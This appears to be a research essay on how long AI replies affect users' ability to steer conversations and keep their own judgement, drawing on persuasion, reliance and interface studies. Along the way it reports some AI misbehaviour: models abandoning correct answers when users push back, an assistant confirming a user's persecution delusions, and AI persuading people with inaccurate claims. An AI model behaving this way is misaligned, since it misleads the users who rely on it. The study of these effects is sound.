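| Topic changes taken up | New topics that the other side develops, as a share of those proposed | Whose subjects the conversation follows | Welcome suggestions look the same as unwelcome ones, and topics nobody raised don't appear |
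| Repair success | User corrections that remove the mistake and its consequences, as a share of all corrections | Whether the user can fix a misunderstanding | Mistakes that users miss don't count, and a model that gives in to every challenge does well |
| User's own goal reached | Whether the user achieved a goal they wrote down before the chat | Whether the conversation served the user's purpose | People can succeed without any control, or change their goal for good reasons |

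Some of the measures can be used to check others. When the woman in Japan tried to describe her English class, the man's "Oh really" could count as a successful initiation for her, but not as a topic change, because he did not develop the topic. Similarly, we can learn little from the floor shares of Scheinberg and colleagues' language learners about whether they could choose what to talk about.

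Researchers measuring repair success should test false corrections as well as true ones, because some of the models in the maths study abandoned correct answers when challenged. An assistant should accept "No, 12 noon" from the person making chilli, but not a user's claim that 12 times 125 grams is 2 kilograms.

The user's goal is the hardest to measure from a transcript. Borysov and Vasylieva's other example is a phone call from Sidney Sheldon's *If Tomorrow Comes*, in which a mother calls her daughter to say a last goodbye without letting her know. The daughter speaks twice as many words (169 to 84), introduces twice as many topics (10 to 5) and has the higher initiative-response index (4.25 to 3.5). But the mother started the call, ended it and did what she set out to do. Someone who heard only the words could easily think the call was a chat about the daughter's wedding.

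Researchers should therefore ask users, before the chat, to write down their goals where the assistant cannot see them. They could ask again afterwards and find out why any goals had changed. If the woman painting her bathroom only wanted to know whether she had to strip the gloss, the first reply was enough, but her later questions about drying times and primer could still have been useful. A count that stopped at the first complete answer, as the test for turn amplification does, would leave out those questions.

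Averaging the six measures into one score would hide these differences and make the result depend on how much weight each measure gets. GPT-5 ranks 14th on YapBench's overall average but first on factual questions, so the average would mislead someone who only asks for facts. A user who writes 40 per cent of the words but whose corrections mostly fail has a more serious problem than the man with the pension plans, who wrote 3 per cent and could still pick every topic.

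AI judges could do some of the coding, but will probably be more reliable on some measures than others. In HumanAgencyBench, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed closely about whether a model had deferred an important decision (alpha of 0.93) and less closely about whether it had encouraged learning (0.63). It should be fairly easy to judge whether a reply mentions a new topic, but it is much harder to judge whether the user wanted to discuss it, and asking the user may be the only reliable way to find out.

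Even the full set of metrics would mainly measure the control users exercise, while conversational agency also depends on what they could have done. To test that, researchers could ask participants at a randomly chosen point to change the subject, request a shorter answer, correct a detail or end the chat, then check whether the next reply complies. They could also randomly assign participants to an assistant with long replies or one with short replies, keeping the offers and questions the same, to measure how much length itself affects users' ability to steer.

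## What long replies do to users' autonomy

A user can lose control of a conversation without any lasting effect on how they think. Getting from long replies to a loss of personal autonomy takes an argument with at least three premises:

1. Long replies reduce a user's chances to steer.
2. People who steer less rely more on the assistant's framing.
3. Relying on that framing weakens their own judgement.

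Suppose the man choosing between two pension plans asks which is better, and the assistant replies with 600 words, treating the choice as a question of fees. By the end, he has forgotten he meant to ask about retiring at 60. He compares the plans on fees because the reply did, and the next time he makes a financial decision, he is worse at working out what matters to him. None of these effects is certain. He might remember his question, decide he doesn't care much about fees, or come away better at comparing pensions.

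To test the whole argument, researchers would have to randomly assign people to receive long or short replies, record how they steered the conversation, and later test their judgement without the assistant. No known experiment has done all of this, so the evidence covers only parts of the argument.

| Premise | What a direct test would compare | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Long replies reduce the chances to steer | How often people object or change the subject after long and short replies | Direct for the number of turns, which hardly changed; indirect for how people use them |
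| People who steer less rely more on the assistant's framing | Reliance among people who can steer and people who cannot | Indirect and mixed |
| Relying on that framing weakens judgement | Later unaided judgement after more and less reliance | Direct for AI help with short maths and reading tasks; missing for framing |

### Whether long replies leave fewer chances to steer

In a text chat, the user always gets the next turn, so long replies reduce the number of chances to steer only if people take fewer turns. In the closest test, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to discuss UK policies with various partners, including two versions of an AI persuader. One averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the other averaged about 55 words and took 92 seconds to reply. People took 6.5 turns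 on average with the first version and 6.4 with the second, so replies five times as long did not reduce the number of turns.

Each turn came after far more text, though, and the researchers did not report whether people used their turns to object or change the subject. Long replies may make turns harder to use well. In the second study in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, only one person in ten directly answered one assistant's clarifying questions, and some had not noticed them. Another version wrote longer answers, sometimes with questions in the middle, and people were more likely to scan these answers than to read them through. A user who misses a question loses a chance to steer the conversation, but when the researchers asked about length, these users tended to say they valued the fuller answers.

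Fuller replies may also leave people with less to ask. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people answered factual questions with help from an invented assistant called Theta. Adding an explanation to Theta's answer made people less likely to ask a follow-up question. The explanation may have discouraged them from probing further, or it may simply have told them what they would have asked. Because the explanations added content as well as length, the result does not isolate the effect of length.

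### Whether steering protects people from the assistant's framing

If people who steer less rely more on the assistant, then people who take more turns should be harder to influence. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found weak evidence of this. Assistants were slightly less successful at persuading people of their answer in conversations with more messages, but the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The link may also exist because people who already disagreed wrote more messages. A larger finding from the same paper suggests that people are not good at protecting themselves. An assistant that had argued for the wrong answer in four earlier rounds persuaded people 89 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for one that had been right in all four.

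By contrast, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that conversations were more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message on the same kind of political issue, by 41 per cent with GPT-4o and 52 per cent with GPT-4.5. This is the opposite of what the second premise predicts, since readers cannot steer a fixed message at all. The comparison does not isolate the effect of steering, because the conversations averaged seven turns and contained much more text, and the AI could answer each person's particular objections. But it does show that giving people turns need not reduce the assistant's influence.

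In *Search or Chat?* (Yu and Karatoprak Ersen, 2026), 194 people learned about debated topics with either a search engine or a chatbot. Search engine users choose which pages to open, while a chatbot selects and arranges the material for them. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they learned or in their critical reflection, though a study of this size could miss a modest difference. In *ReLay* (2026), 50 people read plain-language summaries, and those who took more turns with an interactive version did not gain significantly more understanding.

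Turns are only a rough measure of steering, however. If the man with the pension plans asks four questions about fees, he takes four turns but stays within the frame the assistant chose. People can also misjudge how much they are steering, as some users of the chatbot Day did. A better test would count how often people question the assistant's frame, for instance by asking why fees should decide the matter.

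### Longer answers, trust and checking

Length might also affect users' judgement without changing how they steer the conversation, if they trust longer answers more or check them less carefully. Researchers have tested this more thoroughly than the three premises.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 179 people to estimate the chance that a model's answers were right. Some answers came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and others with only a statement of how sure the model was (about nine words). People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none.

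The longer explanations did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, participants would have rated the right one higher about 54 per cent of the time with long explanations and 57 per cent with none, where guessing would give 50. This is the best evidence that longer answers can raise trust without improving judgement. However, the longer explanations also contained more reasons, so people may have been responding to those rather than to length. The models are now old, and most participants lacked the knowledge to check the answers.

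Results on catching mistakes are less consistent. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 24 people 15 reasoning problems with explanations from GPT-5. The researchers had planted a wrong conclusion in seven of the explanations, and they divided the explanations into three groups by length. The estimated chance that a person caught the error was 25 per cent for short explanations, 54 per cent for medium ones and 31 per cent for long ones.

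This is weak evidence for moderate length. Plausible values range from 36 to 71 per cent for medium explanations and from 17 to 49 per cent for long ones, so the two ranges overlap. The seven wrong explanations were spread over three groups, an average of only two or three each, so one obvious mistake could have raised its group's result. The longest explanation was also only 150 words, half the length of the reply about rice.

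Long replies may also burden users more in speech than on a screen. *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020) found that longer explanations helped people detect errors when they read them on a screen but hindered them when they listened. Condensing the spoken explanations did not help, perhaps because denser speech is harder to follow.

Long replies may also be harder to learn from. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) analyses tutoring logs in which each extra 100 words in the AI's reply was associated with about 20 per cent lower odds that the student showed understanding in the next turn. At that rate, if students showed understanding after 50 per cent of replies of one length, they would do so after about 34 per cent of replies 300 words longer (odds of 0.8³, or 0.51). But students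 with harder problems may have received longer explanations, which would produce the same pattern even if the extra words did no harm. Among replies of the same length, students showed better understanding after those with more concrete detail.

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found no link between the average length of the answers its 407 participants received and how far the assistant persuaded them. But tailoring answers to the user added only 21 words on average, so the study was a weak test of what happens when replies become several times longer.

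### Persuasion and the number of claims

Studies of persuasion show that AI can change what people think, but most of them varied what the AI argued rather than how much it wrote. In an early study, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side, which affected the opinions in their posts and shifted the views they reported in a survey afterwards. The researchers varied the assistant's opinion, so the experiment provides no evidence about length.

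Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran a much larger set of experiments, with 76,977 people in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. They varied the model, its training, its instructions and whether it had personal information about the user. Telling the AI to rely on facts and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Across the different instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a shift in opinion of about 0.3 points on a 100-point scale.

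The researchers measured "information density" as the number of claims per conversation, not per word. A rambling conversation with 20 claims would score higher than a compact one with 10. They did not vary length separately from the number of claims, so their results cannot show whether the same claims would have persuaded people less in fewer words.

The 2026 experiment with the restricted AI comes closer. Limiting the AI to short, slow messages reduced its effect on opinions by 4.2 points, from about 14. That made it as persuasive as champion debaters who had practised against the full version. However, the restriction changed message length, speed and the number of claims at once. Claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and in an analysis of claims and words together, the number of claims was more closely related to persuasion than the number of words.

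A rough calculation from the averages supports their emphasis on the amount of information. The full version wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, with one claim every 52 words, while the restricted version wrote about 350, with one claim every 29. The restricted version persuaded people less even though it made more claims per word, which suggests that the total number of claims mattered more than how compactly the AI stated them. The 92-second wait may also have helped people resist by giving them time to think of objections. The effect was therefore found for a fast AI that made many claims, and nobody has shown that a wordier version of the same case would have persuaded people more.

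Someone who drops an opinion after hearing good evidence has used their judgement well and has not lost autonomy. It is more worrying that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion in the 2026 experiments. The share of false claims was also almost unrelated to people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). People seem to have been persuaded by claims they had no good way to check during the conversation. Among people who answered a survey 5 to 10 months later, the persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

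### Whether reliance weakens judgement

The third premise is about what people can do once the assistant is gone. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested this with 1,222 people in three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In the second fractions experiment, people worked on 11 problems with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used the AI version solved 71 per cent of these, and the others solved 77 per cent.

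The AI was assigned at random, so this is direct evidence that access to help can reduce later performance, at least within a session of about 15 minutes, but it doesn't show whether long replies do. The assistant already had each solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the result. Participants who said they had used it mainly for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent. A full explanation takes more words than a bare answer, so the most harmful use of the AI here may have involved the shortest replies.

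That comparison is less reliable than the main result, because people chose how to use the AI. The 37 who said they had not used it solved 89 per cent of the final problems, compared with 77 per cent for the group that never had access to it. Neither group had any help, so the gap must come largely from differences between the people. Similar differences could explain part of the gap between those who took answers and those who asked for hints.

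Solving fractions is also a narrow part of judgement. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) examines whether people recognise the limits of what they know, which is closer to autonomy. In an experiment with 831 people, access to AI advice reduced the share of questions on which they withheld judgement by about 16 percentage points. Raising the stakes did not significantly change the effect. The researchers did not vary the length of the advice. Participants also still had access to it when they answered, so the effect may not last once they lose access. It remains untested whether accepting an assistant's framing of a decision about a pension or a marriage makes someone a worse judge of later decisions.

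### Feeling more capable and being more capable

People's own accounts suggest that AI increases their agency. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, July 2026), a study by Google's Jigsaw unit and others, followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Participants kept video diaries and gave two-hour interviews in their homes and offices between April and July 2025. The researchers define agency as the ability to take meaningful action to shape the world, which is much broader than the ability to steer a chat.

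The most common experience was a stronger sense of agency. A flight attendant credited AI with helping her become a DJ. A parent in Singapore who had known nothing about autism support for a son now felt able to test clinicians' expertise. These gains often mattered more to people than mistakes did. One business owner's chatbot repeatedly promised her an investor presentation, then failed to produce it ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it, partly because she felt it had helped her escape a religious cult.

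People with unpredictable lives and little support used AI for more sensitive matters and reported the largest gains. Participants with little confidence in their own judgement often deferred to the chatbot, and one got stuck revising the same work emails. Another worried about "getting dumb" after feeling the urge to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum.

Beacock and colleagues warn that feeling greater agency may not lead to a lasting capacity. Some gains could be illusory, or come from confidence without new skills, and repeated delegation could weaken people's abilities even as they feel more capable. Few participants felt any more able to influence institutions or the direction of AI. The study used a small sample of deliberately selected, committed users and had no comparison group, so it describes how people explain their experiences rather than what AI caused. It did not examine reply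 length.

Users can't reliably judge an AI's influence from how they feel, and may overestimate or underestimate it. The German learners' share of the conversation did not predict how satisfied they were with talking to an AI. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' sense of having learned a lot. A user who feels informed after a long reply may therefore be right, but can't tell from the feeling alone.

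### Conversations that could distort judgement

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of lost autonomy in 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

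The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone valued, so they mainly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. A model rated this potential in each conversation from none to severe. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, as when the AI confirmed a user's delusions, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or distorted actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential for any of these distortions appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and under 1 per cent of those on software development.

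The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, and found evidence of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. Some users regretted sending messages that the AI had drafted for them, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message may never return to say so.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but above average when they had apparently adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they didn't realize the beliefs were false. Preference training on ratings like these could teach an assistant to give disempowering replies. However, when the researchers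 used a standard preference model to select among replies to 360 test prompts, the rate of disempowering replies changed little.

A person can have a great deal of control over a conversation and still give up the judgements that matter most to them. Many of the worst conversations Sharma and colleagues described ran to dozens or hundreds of exchanges, in which users kept asking what to say or whether they were right. These users had plenty of turns and generally got what they asked for. In some cases the AI validated a persecution story with words as short as "CONFIRMED". Sharma and colleagues did not study reply length, but their examples fit poorly with the argument that long replies reduce autonomy by giving users fewer chances to steer.

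### When delegating is a choice

A good objection to the whole argument is that handing over a task can itself be an autonomous choice. People let accountants do their tax returns and doctors choose their antibiotics, and nobody thinks less of their judgement. Sharma and colleagues don't count deference as disempowering in itself, and they argue that someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS has lost a skill without losing any power. HumanAgencyBench rewards assistants for refusing to give a verdict, but a refusal may override a user's considered decision to ask for one.

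A fuller answer can also give people more to choose from. If the man with the pension plans asks only about fees, a one-line answer leaves him with the two options and one criterion he started with. A 600-word reply might tell him that he could split his savings between the plans, or that one of them charges people who retire early. He would then be better able to decide, even though he had directed less of the conversation.

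This argument is persuasive for whatever the user actually handed over. *Agentivism* (2026), a paper on learning with AI, argues that delegation can preserve learning when the person still frames the problem, sets the criteria and decides what counts as acceptable reasoning, but undermines it when the system takes over those jobs without the person noticing. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) similarly distinguishes offloading a narrow task, such as arithmetic, from "cognitive surrender", where someone adopts the AI's output as their own answer with little scrutiny. The pension saver may have wanted help comparing the plans without wanting the assistant to decide to compare them by fees. A long reply can make that decision hard to notice, though a short one such as "Plan B, it's cheaper" also makes it for him.

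Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks an AI assistant for a full report on three blood thinners for patients with poor kidney function, covering doses, interactions and the quality of the trials. She gets 2,000 words, skips the introduction, checks the doses against a reference she trusts and rejects one section because it relies on a weak trial. She set the criteria and can tell when the report departs from them. Splitting the report into 20 short messages to give her more chances to redirect the assistant would mostly waste her time.

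Suppose a man types, "Dad died on Tuesday. I keep tidying his shed." The assistant replies with 350 words on the stages of grief, how to register a death and when to seek counselling, and offers to draft a letter to the bank. All of this might be useful within a fortnight. But he hasn't asked for help with anything, and the reply turns what he said into a list of tasks. If he wanted to talk about his father, he now has to set all that aside, and he may not have the energy. "I'm so sorry. What did he keep in there?" would leave him free to talk about the shed, ask about the bank or say nothing more.

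A short reply would not guarantee that he felt heard. In the 2026 persuasion experiment, people rated the restricted AI 6.8 points lower than the full version on how well it understood them. Those conversations were about policy, and the long waits may have lowered the ratings, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a brief reply comes across as sympathetic. He might also prefer the list, because a practical task can be a relief in a bad week.

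Nine words aren't enough for the assistant to determine which he wants, and a wrong guess could harm him more than it would harm the pharmacist. She can discard a bad section in seconds, but he may be less able to question what he reads. Sharma and colleagues found that the potential for distortion was more common in conversations where users showed signs of vulnerability.

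## Settings, rules and interfaces that limit long turns

No default reply length suits both the pharmacist, who wanted 2,000 words, and the grieving man, who might have done better with nine. It therefore matters that people can change the length of replies after a developer has trained the model, by giving it instructions, changing settings, or building an interface that gives users more chances to intervene.

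### Who controls the length of a reply

| Control | Who holds it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| A request such as "keep it short" | The user | It stays in the text of that conversation, but competes with everything that follows |
| A saved instruction or style setting | The user, through a menu | The software applies it to each new conversation until the user changes it |
| A word limit in the system prompt | The company that built the application | Every conversation, usually out of the user's sight |
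| A verbosity parameter, such as low, medium or high | The developer who connects an application to the model | Every request that includes it |
| An output cap, in tokens | The same developer | Every request that includes it |

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* from January 2026 mention a menu where ChatGPT users can choose a base style and adjust traits such as warmth and emoji use. The same entry announces a new system prompt that makes GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by default, so the style changed even for people who had never opened the menu.

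Users also have less authority than the companies whose applications they use. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), developers direct their applications within boundaries that OpenAI sets, and users direct the model's work within those constraints. If a bank limits its assistant to 50 words, a customer who types "explain it properly" may still get a reply of no more than 50 words.

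An output cap always works because software enforces it, but the other controls work only if the model follows them. The planning agent PITCH kept to its word limit on average, while the voice model in the German study took long turns despite an instruction to be brief. Individual messages can exceed a limit even when the average doesn't, so a good test would report the share of replies within the limit at the first, tenth and twentieth turns.

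Repeating an instruction may help a model keep following it. In *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2024) instructed GPT-4 to ask a set number of questions before answering. After each message from the user, the software added a reminder of how many questions were left. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 could adjust the length of a conversation this way.

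Instructions can also go out of date. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* that OpenAI describes this model as more concise by default and suggests revisiting prompts that tell it to be concise. If "be concise" halved the length of a reply, it would cut an older model's 300-word reply to 150 words, but a newer model's 160-word reply to 80, which may be too short. An instruction to stay under 150 words would not have this problem.

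### Why a hard cap does not give users more control

When a reply reaches an output cap, generation stops, even in the middle of a sentence. The model does not adjust the length of its reply to fit the cap unless its instructions mention it. With some reasoning models, the cap also covers reasoning that the user never sees, so a hard question can leave little room for the answer.

Suppose a man choosing between two pension plans asks an assistant which is better. Without a cap, the assistant would write 600 words, give its recommendation near the end, and finish by asking when he wants to retire. If a cap cuts the reply off at 200 words, he gets an explanation of fees but no recommendation or question. He can reply in either case, but after the shortened answer the obvious reply is "go on".

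A user who types "go on" twice to get the rest of a 600-word answer has read the same words in three turns instead of one. He has not influenced what the assistant told him. Itakura and Tsui's method would still count each "go on" as a successful initiation.

A cap may have the useful side effect of cutting off an unwanted offer at the end of a reply. An instruction to finish within 200 words is still better, because the model can put the recommendation first and leave room for the question about retirement.

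### What developers say about length

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits" among the defaults in the first version, from 2024. A model following this default would have had to weigh completeness against the reader's time.

A later, expanded version of OpenAI's Model Spec covered length as part of its broader guidance on style. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a section called "Use appropriate style", which gives default guidance on formatting and delivery. This guidance was meant to make replies clear and usable, whether in bullet points, code or a voice conversation.

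In October 2026, OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance. Newsroom America reports that style should now adapt to people's preferences. A new subsection explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand them.

This could help people who never state a preference, but the model has to guess what they want. A user who receives long replies for a month without complaining may like them, skim them, or not know that shorter ones are available. The change also makes replies harder to assess, because a critic would now need to know what the user preferred before faulting a padded reply as inefficient.

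The language about users has also changed. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) said it wanted models "aligned with the needs of users and developers". A year later, it made faithfulness to human intent the foundation of the document and included facilitating human agency in its five main values. OpenAI defines this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which is closer to personal autonomy than to control of a conversation.

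In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a new passage in which OpenAI warns that a model "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment" when it privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should leave the decision to the user.

Some of the new guidance could make replies longer. According to Mowshowitz, a model should cover all the possibilities in an ambiguous request if it can. For the request about a deposit, that could mean writing both letters. The model should also check with users when it sees an opportunity they might want, which could lead to more offers at the end of replies. But OpenAI also tells the model to seek clarification when needed, so replies could become longer or shorter overall.

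Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but objects to some of the cuts. OpenAI retired some sections as style guidance, including those telling the model to love humanity and be curious, which he thinks are more than matters of style. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, so changes in the wording are better evidence of what OpenAI intends than of how long replies will be.

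Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude was a list of separate principles for choosing between replies. The January 2026 version is a long explanation of the character and values Anthropic hopes Claude will have. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to respect people's right to make their own decisions. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action. A user who gets 300 unwanted words about rice could argue that Claude read the question too liberally, but neither company's approach includes a word limit to check the reply against.

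### Releasing a reply in parts

An interface could release a long reply in parts, pausing after 100 words or so until the user presses a button. If the assistant has already written the rest, the button only hides text, and a user who objects still needs a new reply. The assistant can take the objection into account if it stops writing at each pause. In the example about chilli, "No, 12 noon" would then arrive before the assistant wrote the timetable for dinner at seven.

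A pause delays every user slightly but saves much more time for those who want to redirect the assistant. If a 400-word reply pauses after 100 words, the remaining 300 would take 75 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. If pressing the button takes 3 seconds, the pause saves time on average when more than 4 per cent of users (3/75) would want to redirect the assistant at that point. But if people would have skimmed the rest in 10 seconds, the threshold rises to 30 per cent (3/10). Pauses therefore make more sense for replies that people listen to or read closely.

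An assistant can also ask questions before it answers. Huang and colleagues tested this with two chatbots for Slack, a workplace messaging service. One answered immediately, and the other first asked up to three, five or seven questions, depending on the participant's group. The 24 participants were split evenly among the three groups, and each put three assigned questions to each chatbot.

The assigned questions came from a Reddit forum. Some invited discussion, such as whether any bad situation can become a good one. Others needed a quick answer, such as where to watch a Marvel series. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5:

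| Follow-up questions from the chatbot | Topics that invite discussion | Topics that need a quick answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.64 | 4.36 |
| Up to 3 | 3.44 | 4.13 |
| Up to 5 | 3.57 | 4.20 |
| Up to 7 | 4.33 | 4.17 |

The only significant difference in satisfaction was between the chatbot that asked seven questions and the one that asked none, on topics that invite discussion (p = 0.041). This difference could easily be due to chance, because the researchers made several comparisons and had only 12 conversations with the first chatbot and 44 with the second. Online workers who rated the transcripts found no drastic differences in quality. One participant preferred the direct chatbot when in a rush and the one that asked questions when seeking advice on a real situation.

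The experiment varied the number of questions, not the length of replies, and people might behave differently with questions of their own. The 2026 persuasion experiment varied length but also changed speed.

### Typing at the same time as the chatbot

OverlapBot lets either side start before the other has finished. In *Text Overlap*, Kim, Chang and Bak (2025) first watched seven pairs of people plan a group retreat in a chat window where each could see the other typing. People reacted to unfinished messages with words like "yeah" or answered questions before their partner had finished asking them.

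The researchers then trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to do the same. If the user starts typing while OverlapBot is writing, it abandons its reply and starts a new one. Users can therefore redirect it without looking for a stop button.

Eighteen people chatted with OverlapBot and an ordinary chatbot, in random order, spending ten minutes with each. Users took an average of 13.0 turns with OverlapBot, compared with 7.6 with the ordinary chatbot. OverlapBot itself averaged 16.9 turns, compared with 7.3 for the ordinary chatbot. Users' messages were 31 per cent shorter with OverlapBot, and the chatbot's were 25 per cent shorter.

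Users had more turns with OverlapBot than with the ordinary chatbot, and so more opportunities to steer, but they wrote a smaller share of the text. Their share was an estimated 20 per cent with OverlapBot and about 27 per cent with the ordinary chatbot, based on average message length multiplied by average number of turns. Some of OverlapBot's extra turns were only acknowledgements such as "uh-huh", which take little of the conversation away from the user.

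The study can't show how much of this came from allowing both sides to type at once, because the two chatbots also differed in training. The ordinary chatbot used a version of Llama without the extra training, while OverlapBot's training data included telephone conversations, which have many short turns. *Beyond Turn-taking* (2025), a longer report on the same chatbot, says this data probably made its replies brief. When designing the system, the researchers also assumed that users interrupt to regain control.

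OverlapBot can also interrupt users. Someone typing "How long does rice keep once it's cooked?" might get an answer about dry rice after the fifth word. One participant compared the chatbot to "an annoying friend who interrupts", and another found it unsuitable for more elaborate discussions. The interface also shows text that people might decide not to send. In the study of human pairs, one person felt as if their first thoughts were being watched.

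### Voice models that listen while speaking

Allowing interruptions helps more in voice systems than in text ones, because listeners can't skim. Full-duplex models, which can listen while they speak, allow interruptions, but even recent ones performed unevenly in the DuplexAct tests.

When a user interrupts a voice assistant, the software needs to stop the audio and remove the unplayed part of the reply from the conversation record. Voice models can generate speech faster than they play it, so the record may include sentences the user never heard. If those sentences remain, the model may respond as if the user had heard them. For example, a user who interrupts before a warning about side effects might then never hear it.

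In *DUPLEXGEN*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), a different team from OverlapBot's, studied when people want an assistant to respond. They had 248 people in the United States and Britain read users' remarks a few words at a time. At each possible opening, participants chose whether the assistant should keep listening, offer an acknowledgement such as "uh-huh", or take over.

Participants more often chose acknowledgements in tutoring, planning and interviews, and more often wanted the assistant to take over in negotiation, persuasion and social chat. Five people judged each remark, and the researchers kept their disagreements in the training data. If three chose listening, one an acknowledgement and one taking over, the model learned from a 60-20-20 split instead of a single correct answer. People preferred the turn-taking of a voice model trained on the resulting dialogues.

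These results mainly concern how the assistant should behave while the user is talking. The remarks averaged 25 words and had about six points where the assistant could speak. Better timing could keep an assistant from cutting off a learner who pauses to think, but it doesn't guarantee that the learner can stop a long explanation. The participants also read the remarks instead of hearing them, so they couldn't use tone of voice as a guide.

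### Showing users whether a reply meets their goals

A display can help users steer a conversation without shortening replies. *OnGoal* (Coscia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes one added to an ordinary chat window. A language model identifies the user's goals and marks whether each reply confirms, contradicts or ignores them. Users can open an explanation, highlight the relevant text or check how several replies have addressed a goal. If the man with the pension plans had mentioned retiring at 60, a mark showing that the assistant had ignored this could have reminded him to ask again.

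Twenty people used an AI chat to write an article that would satisfy two bosses with conflicting demands, such as informal versus technical language. Ten used OnGoal, and ten used a version of it without the evaluations. Everyone could see the same six goals, and the live task lasted 15 minutes.

| Average result | Without evaluations | With OnGoal |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 2.7 |
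| Effort of reviewing progress (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Time spent reading | 66.5 seconds | 56.8 seconds |
| Time spent evaluating the latest reply | 29.8 seconds | 34.1 seconds |
| Time spent reviewing earlier replies | 19.7 seconds | 24.4 seconds |
| Goals confirmed | 3.8 | 3.7 |

The evidence was strong that OnGoal reduced mental demand and reviewing effort, but weak for the differences in time. OnGoal users seem to have spent less time reading and more time checking. The three measured times add up to about 115 seconds in both groups. OnGoal users did not satisfy more goals, at least according to the system's own evaluations.

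OnGoal users nevertheless felt that the replies met their goals more often (4.5 out of 5, compared with 4.1). They also tended to agree with the system's evaluations, and were more confident when they did. The display may have helped them notice things they would have missed, or it may have led them to accept a reply as good enough. Such displays are meant to help people question an AI's replies, but they can also lead people to rely on a second AI's judgement.

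The researchers supplied the six goals, so the study doesn't show how well people would do if OnGoal had to infer what they wanted. OnGoal can only track goals that appear in the conversation, so it would have been even less useful to the pension saver if he had forgotten to mention retirement.

### The costs of shorter turns

A short reply can leave out something the user needs. Suppose a user has saved the instruction "one sentence only" and asks how to remove limescale from a toilet. The assistant says to pour in an acid descaler and leave it for an hour, but doesn't warn that mixing the descaler with bleach releases poisonous chlorine gas.

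The saved instruction did not force the assistant to omit the warning, because "Use an acid descaler, never with bleach" is only seven words. A model can put the warning first if it treats safety as more important than the timing. A hard cap cuts the end of a reply regardless of its importance, so it will remove a warning that comes last. Length penalties in training also discourage expressions of doubt, and instructions to be brief might do the same.

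Short replies can also create extra work. Someone who needs 600 words about pensions and gets 60 at a time has to ask for more nine times. In pilot sessions for the Slack study, ten or more follow-up questions tired people out and made sessions last more than an hour and a half. Laban and colleagues found that models did worse when users supplied the details of a task gradually, so spreading a task over more turns could also make the replies worse.

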